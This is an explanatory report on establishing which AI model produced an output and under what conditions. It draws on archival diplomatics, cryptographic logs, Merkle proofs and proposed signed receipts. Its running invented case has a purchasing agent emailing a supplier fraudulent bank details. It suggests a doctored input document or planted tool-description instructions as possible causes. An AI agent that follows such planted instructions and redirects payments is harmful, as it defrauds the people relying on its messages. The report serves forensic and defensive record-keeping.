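# Chain of Custody for AI Outputs: Verifying Which Model Produced an Output and Under What Conditions

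## What it takes to say which model produced an output

Output attribution is the practice of establishing which AI model produced a particular text, image or action, and under what settings, with evidence that an outsider can check. The phrase "chain of custody" comes from forensic work, where it means a documented, unbroken account of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. For an AI output, the account runs from generation to whoever later has to rely on the output, such as an auditor or a court. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of AI-generated content among the unsolved technical problems of governing AI. Verification there means that developers or third parties can check claims about a system. An attribution claim states that a named version of a named model produced a particular output under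 stated conditions.

An invented case shows what such a claim involves. A manufacturing firm runs a purchasing agent, an AI system that writes to suppliers through the firm's email and order software. A bearings supplier receives a 400-token message (roughly 300 words) from the agent's address. The message confirms an order, mentions a late delivery, and includes an instruction to change the bank details the supplier holds for the firm, so that a rebate goes to a new account. The supplier pays €180,000 into that account, which turns out to be unconnected to the firm.

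The firm says it set up the agent to use one named model, and it suspects that the provider (the company that runs the model and returns its outputs) quietly substituted a cheaper one. The provider blames the firm's own instructions, or a doctored document the agent had read. The supplier thinks somebody at the firm wrote the paragraph about the bank account. The parties share only the text of the message. In *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, a one-person proposal to the body that sets internet standards, Flores (2026) writes that such disputes usually end with no party having evidence, so the account of whoever controlled the pipeline prevails.

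### Why the message does not settle the matter

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. Software samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the top token has a 64% chance of being drawn and the bottom one 2%. The top token's chance rises to 87% at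 temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2.

The exponential in that formula is never zero, so every token has some chance at every step, and a model that samples from its full distribution can in principle produce any text that can be built from its vocabulary. Many services exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some texts, but an investigator would have to know the cutoff to tell which ones. Asking whether a given model *could* have written the bank message is therefore close to useless.

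*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the smallest average error anyone can reach when deciding which of two sources produced a text. If both sources are equally likely beforehand and the examiner knows both perfectly, that error is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the sources produce every text equally often) to 1 (no text could come from both). Schnell's two sources are a human and a machine, but the formula also holds for two models.

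A text can supply a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the message is if one attribution claim is true than if its rival is. Small differences per token compound, so if model A gave each token a probability 2% higher, on geometric average, than model B did, the ratio over 400 tokens would reach $1.02^{400}$, or about 2,750 to one. But the probabilities depend on everything in the model's input, including the firm's instructions and the email thread, and nobody can compute either side of the ratio without it. The new account number, the part of the message that matters most, also carries the least information about the model. If the number was already somewhere in the agent's input, almost any competent model would have copied it with probability near one, so the digits are evidence about the document they came from.

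Models also converge on similar wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, since even answers with different ideas scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the similarity measure. That objection is fair for creativity but makes little difference to attribution, because models are no easier to tell apart when their wording is similar due to a shared prompt. A note about an order and a bank account also leaves much less room for varied wording than a request for a metaphor about time.

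Still, text carries more evidence of its source than most people would have guessed a year ago. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether leading models could name the model that wrote a single text, with no tools and no list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies the rate was at most 35%, and texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were usually attributed to Claude. So if the bank message were attributed to Claude, Kimi K3 could still have written it. The test also included no business correspondence.

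Asking the agent to name its model doesn't help much, because the answer is sampled like any other text. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey of 190 models, found that about 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Kimi K2.5 identified itself as Claude. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used indirect questions and got flatly wrong claims in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. The four reasoning models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) named their model family correctly in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. Even a correct answer would prove little, because whoever runs the agent can instruct it to give any name.

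A product name can also refer to more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says the menu entry "GPT-6" leads to GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and to GPT-6 Astra at the highest. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that lets a second model continue a streamed reply after a safety filter stops the first, so one message can contain text from both. The reply's metadata marks the handoff, but a firm that saved only the text would lose that record. To handle this, evaluation software from the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) records the model requested and the model that answered as separate entries.

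### Weights, versions and settings

A model name stands for a file of weights, the numbers set in training that the model uses to compute its scores. A company that changes the weights has made a new version, even if it keeps the name. OpenAI's model list includes the plain name gpt-4o as well as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A dated name like these refers to a snapshot with fixed weights, while a plain name can be an alias that the company may later point at a different snapshot. An attribution claim that gives only the alias could mean any snapshot the alias has pointed to. Companies also withdraw versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 1 December 2026 as the date for removing three image models from its service, including one called chatgpt-image-latest.

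The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines, so customers see only the inputs and outputs. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which makes it easier to check what the model does but harder to tell who was running it. Hosts often quantise the weights, storing each number in, say, 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The result is a near copy whose scores differ slightly from the original's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different hosts, which is consistent with differences in quantisation, serving software and prompt templates.

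Identical weights can produce different text from the same request. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,010 when the fours are added first. Graphics processors change the order depending on how many other requests they are handling, so fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output twice, as the same paper explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In the toy vocabulary above, a rounding error can decide whether a random draw right at the 0.637 boundary picks the first token or the second, and every later token builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism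 in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the problem when the software always takes the top token, but fast services generally use fewer bits. So if the provider reran the firm's request once and got a message without the bank paragraph, that would do little to clear the provider.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the deployer, here the firm, places before the conversation. Tools are functions the model can call, such as an order lookup, and their results are added to the text from which the model continues. Together with the sampling settings, numerical precision, software and hardware, these make up the serving conditions, meaning everything besides the weights that shaped the output. Even the customer cannot see some of these conditions. The survey of 190 models began with 238 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and found only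 180 that at least one host served without adding hidden tokens. The other ten were open-weight models that its author ran directly. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that altered some answers without notice when they detected a suspected attempt to copy the model.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A record of all this is worth little if its keeper can edit it afterwards. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short value of fixed length. Changing even one digit in the file produces a completely different value, and finding a second file with the same value is infeasible by design. But a hash alone does not protect against someone who alters the file and replaces the hash to match.

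A digital signature closes that gap. The provider keeps a private key, which is needed to make the signature, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check who signed and that the data are unchanged. A timestamp adds a date, but a date from the provider's own clock requires trusting the provider. A careful party therefore has an independent service sign the hash together with the time on the service's own clock.

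Suppose the provider had signed the 400 tokens, together with the model's name, as they left its servers. The supplier could then check whether the bank paragraph was among them. If the signature failed, something changed the text after generation, though it might only have been the agent's email software adding a footer, since the kind of signature Flores specifies covers the exact bytes. A valid signature would rule out tampering along the way, but it would not show that the named model produced the text, because a provider can put a valid signature on a false name (archivists separate an authentic record from a reliable one for much the same reason). If the name were false, the supplier would have lasting proof that the provider made the false statement.

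### Four different questions

"Which model wrote this?" can mean four different questions: whether AI was involved, which company's model it was, which exact version it was, and what serving conditions it ran under. The parties in the purchasing case are arguing about different questions.

The supplier suspects that an AI was involved. Detection now works very well in plain cases. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. But even a correct verdict on the prose would not settle the supplier's suspicion, because a clerk, or a thief with a clerk's password, could have dictated the change of account and left the wording to the agent. Detection is also less reliable in such cases. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 96.5% of texts when the ideas also came from an AI, but in 81% when a human had supplied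 the ideas, a group that includes human drafts with only a light AI polish.

The firm is complaining about the version. If the provider substituted anything, it was most likely a cheaper model from the same family, which is the hardest kind of substitution to detect from text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) reports results from classifiers trained on ordinary answers to open-ended prompts. The classifiers distinguished eight model families with 81% accuracy, where guessing would score 12.5%. They distinguished two Llama models with only 61% to 72% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Results like those for the eight families might settle a dispute over which company's model wrote the message, but results like those for the Llama models would be weak support for an accusation of fraud.

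The provider's defence rests on serving conditions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) separates these from the model by treating a text $y$ as drawn from $p_M(y \mid g)$, where $M$ is the model and $g$ is the prompt, the context and whatever else affects generation. The paper aims to identify the family to which $M$ belongs, so its method has to withstand changes in $g$. The dispute over the bank details, however, is mostly about $g$. Somebody or something put an account number into the agent's input, and even a perfect identification of $M$ would not reveal who or what did so.

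### The order of work

Records made when the output was generated come first, because they can help answer all four questions and nobody can make them afterwards. Schnell likewise advises preserving evidence during the work over inferring its history from style. Next come checks on the machine or the service, which test whether the records are true. An investigator may obtain a hardware-signed report of what software was running, run the claimed model again, or put test questions to the service from outside. These checks are time-limited because the provider may retire the version or change its settings. Examination of the output itself comes last and matters most when the records are missing. The examiner looks for traces of style and for a watermark, if the provider planted one. The purchasing firm kept no records that the other two would accept, so it starts at the second stage and has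 only as long as the provider keeps that version running.

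## Define the claim: tests of authenticity from archival science

To convince the provider and the supplier, the purchasing firm would have needed a record of the message that outsiders had reason to accept. Archivists have long worked on this problem through diplomatics, the study of a document's creation, form and transmission to judge whether it is genuine.

According to *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989), a document in the ancient world counted as authentic if a temple, treasury or public office had kept it. People abused the rule by depositing forgeries in record offices. A more critical method grew out of a quarrel between religious scholars. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck published principles for judging old parchments and wrongly declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery. His mistake discredited a class of royal charters, most of them held at the Benedictine monastery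 of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He sorted about 200 documents into categories and examined their ink, script, language, abbreviations, formulas and seals.

Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, adapted the method to modern records in a series of six articles, "Diplomatics: New Uses for an Old Science". In *Diplomatica*, the Italian edition of the series, Duranti (2025) explains that the first diplomatists studied isolated documents, whereas modern ones study documents in groups. The agent's email belongs to such a group because it followed from an order, an email thread and a series of tool calls.

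### Authentic, reliable and true

Medieval owners who lost a charter to fire or war sometimes wrote a replacement with the same content and forged the signature and seal. Duranti calls such a charter false as a document but historically authentic, because the facts in it were true. The bank message, by contrast, came from the agent's usual address and mentioned a real order, so it might pass every test of form and still give a false account number.

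Duranti leads InterPARES, an international research project on electronic records, which began in 1999 and turned these distinctions into working definitions. *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (InterPARES, 2002) defines an authentic record as one that is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption. A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from other records, such as the people involved, the dates and the matter it concerns. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered in all essential respects.

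Reliability is a separate quality, which Duranti (1999), in *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*, describes as a record's ability to stand for the facts it is about. In *Trusted Data Forever*, Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues (2022) add accuracy, meaning that the data in the record are unchanged and unchangeable. Accuracy overlaps with integrity but draws attention to single items, such as an account number.

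Archival integrity is a looser standard than a matching hash. InterPARES accepts that the stored bits may change as long as the message stays the same, and for an email the plain text may be enough if it comes with the author, addressees and date. A footer that breaks the bank message's digital signature would therefore leave its archival integrity intact. Someone has to judge which changes are essential, and in the bank message a single altered digit matters more than a rewritten paragraph. A hash check avoids that judgement, but when it fails, an examiner still has to find out what changed.

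Archivists also require an archival bond, the relationship that links a record to the others from the same activity. A paper document's place in a file shows the bond, but in digital systems somebody has to write it into the metadata. Duranti, quoted in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, says that without the bond there is no record. InterPARES found that many of the systems it studied did not capture it. This would be a serious gap for the bank message, because the link to the document that supplied the new account number is the best lead on the fraud.

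### Is a model's output a record?

*The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments* (Duranti and Thibodeau, 2006) defines a record as a document that someone makes or receives in the course of a practical activity and sets aside for action or reference. A record must have a fixed form, stable content, links to other records, an administrative context, the necessary persons and an action it is part of. The first phase of InterPARES found records in only 12 of the 22 systems it examined, mainly because the objects in the others lacked a fixed form or stable content.

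The second phase studied interactive systems and allowed for bounded variability, in which form or content may vary within fixed rules set by the author. An online sales catalogue is an example because customers see different pages, but the same choices always bring up the same page. The system therefore keeps the whole catalogue even though nobody sees all of it.

Duranti and Thibodeau's test predates language models but is easy to apply to them. A model that samples its answers fails the test, because the same request can produce a different message each time and the range of possible messages has no useful limit. Being able to generate similar text therefore does not mean that the service has kept the bank message. A saved copy does have a fixed form and stable content. Duranti and Thibodeau class the captured output of a changing system as a static document, which can become a record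 if the other conditions hold.

Medieval notaries could save the information needed to write a deed instead of its full text. They wrote the date, the parties and the property on the folded corner of a blank parchment, a note they called an *imbreviatura*, and used a book of formulas to write out the full deed only if somebody asked for it. For a model, the prompt, settings and random seed would be the note, and the weights and serving software would be the book. But rounding differences can make a second run of a model produce different text, whereas the notary's note and book always gave the same deed. The keeper of an AI output should therefore save its text as well as the prompt, settings, seed, weights and software.

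Two of the systems in the article show how a service can fail to keep records. VanMap, Vancouver's city mapping system, overwrote its data at each update, so it could not reproduce the map behind an earlier decision. A provider that points an alias at a new snapshot without logging the change creates a similar gap. An online atlas of Antarctica could reproduce a display from the same selections, but it stored no date, addressee or purpose for any display. A chat reply pasted into an empty file lacks the same information.

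An agent's transcript, the running log of its inputs, replies and tool calls, is harder to classify because it keeps growing. Duranti and Thibodeau suggest setting end points at which such a system produces a document of its state. The purchasing agent could close and save a transcript each time it sends a message. The saved version has to include the tool results. If it held only the query for the supplier's bank details, and the viewing software ran that query again, an investigator would see the current account number, which may differ from the one the agent received. If the agent's software replaces early steps with a summary to save space, the firm has to keep the original steps too. The viewer can hide long results, since the full content remains in storage.

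### Who wrote the message?

Duranti holds that every document involves at least an author, a writer and an addressee, though one person can fill several roles. InterPARES adds the originator and the creator. The purchasing case involves two documents, the reply that the provider's service returned to the firm and the email that the firm's agent sent to the supplier.

| Role | Meaning | Provider's reply to the firm | Email to the supplier |
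|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Has the authority to issue the record, or is the person in whose name it goes out | Provider | Firm |
| Writer | Has the authority and capacity to word the content | No clear candidate | Officer who answers for the agent's instructions |
| Originator | Holds the electronic address where the record was generated or sent | Provider | Firm |
| Addressee | The person for whom the record is intended | Firm | Supplier |
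| Creator | Makes or receives the record and keeps it among its own | Provider and firm, each for its own copy | Firm and supplier, each for its own copy |

The model is not in the table, although it generated the words. Duranti, in the third part of *Diplomatics*, reserves these roles for persons who can hold rights and duties. She rejects a proposal to count system designers as co-authors of electronic records, and points out that WordPerfect is not the author of a letter typed in it. She treats software as an instrument of human will. Duranti and Thibodeau apply the same reasoning to cash machines: the bank officers who set the policies are in effect the writers of the transaction records.

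That reasoning is harder to apply when the instrument is a language model. The bank's officers decided in advance what each transaction record would contain, but nobody at the firm chose the wording of the bank paragraph, and perhaps nobody wanted such a paragraph at all. An officer of the firm is therefore its writer only in a loose sense but, unlike the model, can be held responsible for it. Duranti distinguishes competence, the authority and capacity to perform an act, from responsibility, the obligation to answer for it. A model has the capacity to word a message, and a firm can let it do so on the firm's behalf, but the model cannot pay damages or lose a licence. The practical solution is to name the officer as writer and record the model in a separate field as the instrument, which is what an attribution claim is then mostly about.

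A provider that signs a statement about an output resembles the countersigner, one of Duranti's optional persons. A countersigner vouches that a document was formed by the proper procedure but takes no responsibility for its content. The provider could likewise vouch that a named model returned a particular 400-token output without vouching that an account number in it is correct.

Authorship does not depend on knowledge either. Duranti opens the article with Charles II of England's joke that his words were his own but his actions were his ministers'. In the documents, the king is the author of all his acts, even those he knew nothing about. By that logic, if a doctored document led the agent to write the bank paragraph, the firm is still the author of the email, and the email is an authentic record with false content. If a thief used a clerk's password to send it, the email is a forgery,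 even though it came from the firm's address. Who bears the €180,000 loss is a separate legal question.

### Paradata and serving conditions

The roles in the table leave out most of what shaped the output. Archivists call the missing part paradata, which covers the procedures and tools used to create or process information and the people who carried out those procedures. Serving conditions, such as the system prompt and numerical precision, are the technical part of paradata.

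Franks contrasts paradata with explainable AI in slides for archivists. Explainable AI research investigates why a tool gave a certain output for a certain input, whereas paradata documents why and how someone used the tool in a particular setting, and with what effect. Her questions for archivists include what records exist of decisions to buy or deploy an AI system. In the purchasing case, such records would show who chose the model and who allowed an agent that reads outside documents to write to suppliers about bank accounts.

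InterPARES Trust AI, the current phase of InterPARES, runs from 2021 to 2026. Its researchers recommend preserving paradata to document the AI process, according to *Paradata*, published by AIIM, an association of information managers. RIMPA (2025), an Australian records-management body, wants archivists to apply paradata throughout an AI system's life instead of only at the start or end. In *Documenting AI Use in Humanities Research*, Huvila argues that existing documentation frameworks often stress the technical side and overlook the human one.

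There is less agreement on what to write down. Cameron, Franks and colleagues find that AI systems and their designers both produce paradata, and that archivists still need to develop the skills and vocabulary to identify the relevant parts. According to an event notice on Meetup, staff at the National Archives of Norway are working on an ontology, a formal scheme of terms and relations.

Much of this work starts from archives that use AI on their own holdings, for example to read handwriting. *AI in Archival Science* (Shinde, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 papers that also concern AI as a tool for archival work. An archive that runs its own tool can document it fully. The purchasing firm can document its own instructions and decisions, but it has to ask the provider which weights, software and precision produced the reply.

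### A checklist for an attribution claim

InterPARES distinguishes presuming that a record is authentic from verifying it. A presumption rests on how the creator made and kept the record. For a presumption, requirement A.1 lists the attributes that the creator must link to each record, and A.2 to A.8 cover procedures such as limiting who can alter or destroy records, guarding against loss and deciding which copy is authoritative. Verification is used when the presumption is weak, and involves examining the record and comparing it with other sources.

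Duranti (2007) says in *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records* that diplomatics can be used both to assess existing records and to design new systems. The checklist below, which combines the InterPARES requirements with paradata, can be used for both purposes. Its last column lists the party that could fill in each field in the purchasing case.

| Field | What to enter | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
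| Output | Exact text or file, with attachments and a hash | Firm and supplier; provider if it kept a copy |
| Author and addressee | Who issued the output, and to whom | Firm and supplier |
| Writer | Officer who answers for the agent's instructions | Firm |
| Originator | Accounts and addresses used to generate and send it | Provider and firm |
| Action | Order, payment or other business it belongs to | Firm and supplier |
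| Dates | Generation, sending, receipt and filing | Each party for its own step |
| Links | Request identifier, email thread, earlier agent steps, source of the account number | Firm, if it kept the transcript |
| Model | Developer, dated version, model requested and model that answered | Provider |
| Conditions set by the deployer | System prompt, full input, tools and their results | Firm |
| Conditions set by the provider | Hidden instructions, precision, software and hardware, and any sampling settings the firm left open | Provider |
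| Later changes | Edits, footers, format conversions and annotations | Whoever made them |
| Custody | Holder of the authoritative copy, and everyone able to alter or delete it | Each keeper |
| Support | Who vouches for each entry, and what outside evidence backs it | Each party, plus any independent witness |

The InterPARES requirements for a presumption of authenticity are cumulative, so each one that the creator meets makes the presumption stronger. An attribution claim, by contrast, must identify the exact output and the exact model version. If either is missing, it is unclear what the claim is about, even if every other field is filled. Other gaps matter less if the claim marks them as unknown. For example, a claim that gives the version but not the precision is still enough to answer the firm's complaint about a cheaper model.

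The entries must also date from the time of the output. InterPARES gives the example of a distribution list whose members change, where the creator must keep the version of the list that applied when each record went out. Similarly, if an entry names a model alias, the creator must keep a record of which model the alias pointed to when the output was produced.

Stricter rules apply once an archive or another custodian takes over the records. The custodian can vouch for a copy only if it can show unbroken custody, working security controls and documentation of how it made its copies. InterPARES uses the term "chain of preservation" for controls that cover a record's whole life, starting at its creation. A forensic chain of custody often starts only when an investigator collects the evidence, which would be too late to catch a change the firm or the provider had already made.

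### When the record-keeper is a party to the dispute

The main objection to using diplomatics here is that it presumes a trustworthy record-keeper. InterPARES notes that archival theory and the law presume a record authentic if its creator relies on it in the ordinary course of business. A provider may well rely on its own logs, for instance to bill customers. But the firm suspects this provider of swapping the model, and the log may be the only document that names the model that ran. Presuming that the log is right would decide the dispute without examining it.

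Duranti (2002) writes that electronic records can no longer be presumed authentic just because their creator relied on them and custody was unbroken. The keeper has to show that its processes met set requirements, or someone has to verify the records. InterPARES lists verification methods that include comparison with copies held elsewhere, registers of incoming and outgoing records, audit trails and the testimony of a trusted third party.

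In the purchasing case, an examiner could compare the provider's copy of the reply, the firm's copy of the sent email and the supplier's copy of the received one. If the bank paragraph is in all three, it was there when the reply left the provider. If it is missing only from the provider's copy, someone or something at the firm probably added it, unless the provider has altered its copy. A signature made at the time of the reply would rule out later alteration by the provider, and a tamper-evident log would make it hard to delete the entry unnoticed. With both in place, the other parties would still have to trust that the provider made an honest statement when it signed, but not that it kept honest records for years afterwards.

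They would still have to trust it for that moment. InterPARES understands authentication as a declaration by someone with the authority to make it, and notes that in public-key systems the word means only proof of identity and key ownership. A false model name in a signed log is much like a forgery in an ancient record office. Comparing copies of the log cannot expose it, because neither the firm nor the supplier saw which weights ran. Detecting it requires checking the machine or the service, and the model can be rerun only if somebody saved the full input.

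## Record the output and its conditions when it is generated

An investigator needs more than the typed prompt to rerun the purchasing firm's request. By the time the agent wrote about the bank account, its software had sent the model a system prompt, a list of tools, the supplier's emails and the results of earlier tool calls. The input was probably slightly different at every earlier step, so the unit to record is the single model call, meaning one request to the provider and the response to it.

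### What to save for each call

| What to save | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Exact output, including tool calls | Whether the bank paragraph was in the provider's reply or somebody added it later |
| Full input, including documents and tool results | Where the account number came from, and how probable the message was under any model |
| System prompt and its version | Whether the firm's instructions asked for such a paragraph or allowed it |
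| Tool definitions | Which actions the model could take, and whether a tool's description contained planted instructions |
| Model requested and model that answered, with dated versions | Which model the provider says it used |
| Hash of the weights | Whether two servers using the same model name ran the same file |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Whether a rerun gave different text only because of different random draws |
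| Numerical precision, hardware and software build | Whether a rerun differs because of rounding or because another model ran |
| Time and request identifier | Which snapshot an alias pointed to, and which entry in the provider's log matches the firm's |
| Requester | Which account and login made the call |

The firm should save the exact data it sends and receives over the network, because the version on a user's screen may leave out tool calls or change the formatting. The provider has to supply the weight hash, precision and software build.

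The provider should also keep the token IDs and any hidden reasoning, both of which customers rarely get. The same text can split into tokens in more than one way, and a rerun that starts from a different split gives different probabilities. Many models also reason at length before answering, and the probabilities of the visible answer depend on that reasoning, which the provider withholds or summarises.

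Storage is a fairly small obstacle. An input of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes of English text, so a million such inputs take up about 80 gigabytes before compression. System prompts and tool definitions repeat from call to call, so the firm can store each version once and refer to it by its hash.

### Making later changes visible

After a loss of €180,000, both the firm and the provider might be tempted to edit their records. The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which the logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

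$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. If somebody edits entry 500, its hash changes and so does every hash after it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that links records this way, with optional signatures.

The person who keeps a hash chain can still edit entry 500 and recompute all the later hashes. The edit can be detected only if someone else saved one of the replaced hashes. Checking a single entry also takes a lot of data. To prove that the first of 1,048,576 entries belongs to the chain, the keeper has to supply a 32-byte value for each of the 1,048,575 later entries, about 34 megabytes in total.

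A Merkle tree needs far less. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one for logs of website certificates, and the same construction works for any data. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value called the root remains:

$$\text{leaf} = H(\texttt{00} \,\|\, e), \qquad \text{node} = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

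The prefixes 00 and 01 stop anyone from passing off a node inside the tree as an entry.

Suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the bank message is entry 3. The supplier already has the message and hashes it. The log operator supplies three more values: the hash of entry 2, the hash that covers entries 0 and 1, and the hash that covers entries 4 to 7. The supplier combines its own hash with each of these in turn and checks that the result equals the root. Every extra hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so for a log of 1,048,576 entries, which is $2^{20}$, the proof has

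$$\log_2 1{,}048{,}576 = 20 \text{ hashes}, \qquad 20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes.}$$

A log of a billion entries needs only ten more hashes. The supplier also learns nothing about the firm's other messages, since it sees only their hashes.

The supplier still has to know that it has the right root. The log operator therefore signs the root, the number of entries and the time together as a signed tree head. After the log grows, the operator can issue a consistency proof, a list of hashes showing that the old tree is the beginning of the new one. Laurie and colleagues give the proof's maximum length as $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 21 for the log above. An operator who has deleted or changed an old entry cannot produce a valid consistency proof.

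Most customers won't ask for these proofs, so an outside party called a witness can do it for them. The witness keeps the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the two are consistent. An independent timestamp service can also date the tree head, and one timestamp covers every entry in the tree. The timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but not how long before then it was created. If the provider adds an entry in June about a call in March, the entry first appears under a June tree head, so an investigator can see that it was added late.

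### Receipts that travel with the output

The supplier has no access to either company's log, so it needs evidence that arrives with the message. A receipt is a signed statement, issued with an output, that gives the model, the time and the hashes of the input and output. Several people proposed receipt formats in 2026, nearly all as Internet-Drafts. These are working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and they lapse after six months unless the author renews them. Many carry the line "Intended status: Standards Track", which records only what the author hopes the draft will become.

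Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, has the provider's server sign a hash of the output together with:

- the model's name and version, and a hash of its weights
- a hash of the prompt
- the time, a one-time random number and a running sequence number.

The signing key belongs to one deployment of the model and lasts days or weeks. When the provider sets up the deployment, it signs another record that ties this key to the weight hash, so an auditor can trace a single answer to a particular weights file. Sharif's individual draft expired on 2 October 2026, and no later version has appeared.

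Flores has the customer choose a fresh random number for each request, which the provider must copy into the signed seal so that nobody can pass off an old answer as the reply to a new request. The seal also contains a hash of the request as the provider received it, so a customer that kept its own copy can tell whether somebody changed the request on the way. If the provider streams the answer, it sends one seal naming the model before the text starts and another covering the text at the end.

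Flores's design works best against a middleman. Suppose the firm orders model X through a marketplace and gets the cheaper model Y. The marketplace can remove Y's seal, forge a seal for X or pass on Y's genuine seal. A missing seal reveals the tampering if the provider has publicly declared that it seals every response. Forging a seal requires the provider's private key, and the genuine seal identifies the model as Y. The design doesn't help if the provider itself swapped the models and signed the wrong name. Flores's draft is current until 8 February 2027, but it too is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted.

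Neither format has a field for the seed, the sampling settings or the serving software. Flores's request hash covers any settings the customer sent, but not the provider's defaults. A receipt in either format would therefore help with the firm's complaint about a cheaper model, but an investigator would still have to guess why a rerun produced a different output. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) includes the generator's parameters, but that draft lapsed on 6 November. Tsyrulnikov (2026) ties receipts to hardware attestation but does not cover graphics processors, on which most large models run.

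The IETF's work on supply chain integrity, transparency and trust (SCITT) has a much firmer standing. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design for logging signed statements. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, so it went through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community. (*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* has only Experimental status.) An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a log operator. The operator checks the signature, checks the statement against its published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a signed proof of inclusion. SCITT also calls this proof a "receipt", but unlike Sharif's and Flores's receipts, which come from the provider and describe an output, it comes from the log operator and shows that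 somebody registered a statement.

The two kinds can be used together. A provider could sign a receipt for the bank message, register it in a SCITT log and send the supplier both documents. It would not have to show the message to the log operator, since the design allows statements about a hash. The IETF has not settled which facts a statement about an AI output must contain. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents, all of them individual drafts. Judging by their titles, about half were on AI models or agents.

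### How a sound log can still mislead

A log can contain false entries, just as a valid signature can cover a false model name. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only who made a statement, so exposing a false model name still requires outside evidence, such as hardware attestation or a rerun. The log then prevents the provider from changing its original claim to fit that evidence.

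Entries can also be missing. An issuer may register some statements and hold back others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting any statement that lacks proof of registration. With Sharif's sequence numbers, a jump from 847,293 to 847,295 shows that a receipt is missing, but only an auditor who can see the whole sequence can detect it. A customer can check more easily by comparing the calls on its bill with the calls in the log, since providers charge for use.

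A dishonest operator might also keep two logs and, as Laurie and colleagues warn, show different clients inconsistent versions. The supplier might get a tree head that includes the bank message while an auditor gets one that omits it, and each version would pass every test when checked alone. The two parties can detect this by comparing tree heads, or they can refuse any tree head that too few witnesses have signed. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends requiring a set number of signatures from a fixed pool. If the pool has 15 witnesses and clients require ten signatures, two conflicting tree heads need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses must have signed both. If clients required only seven, two separate groups could each sign a different version in good faith.

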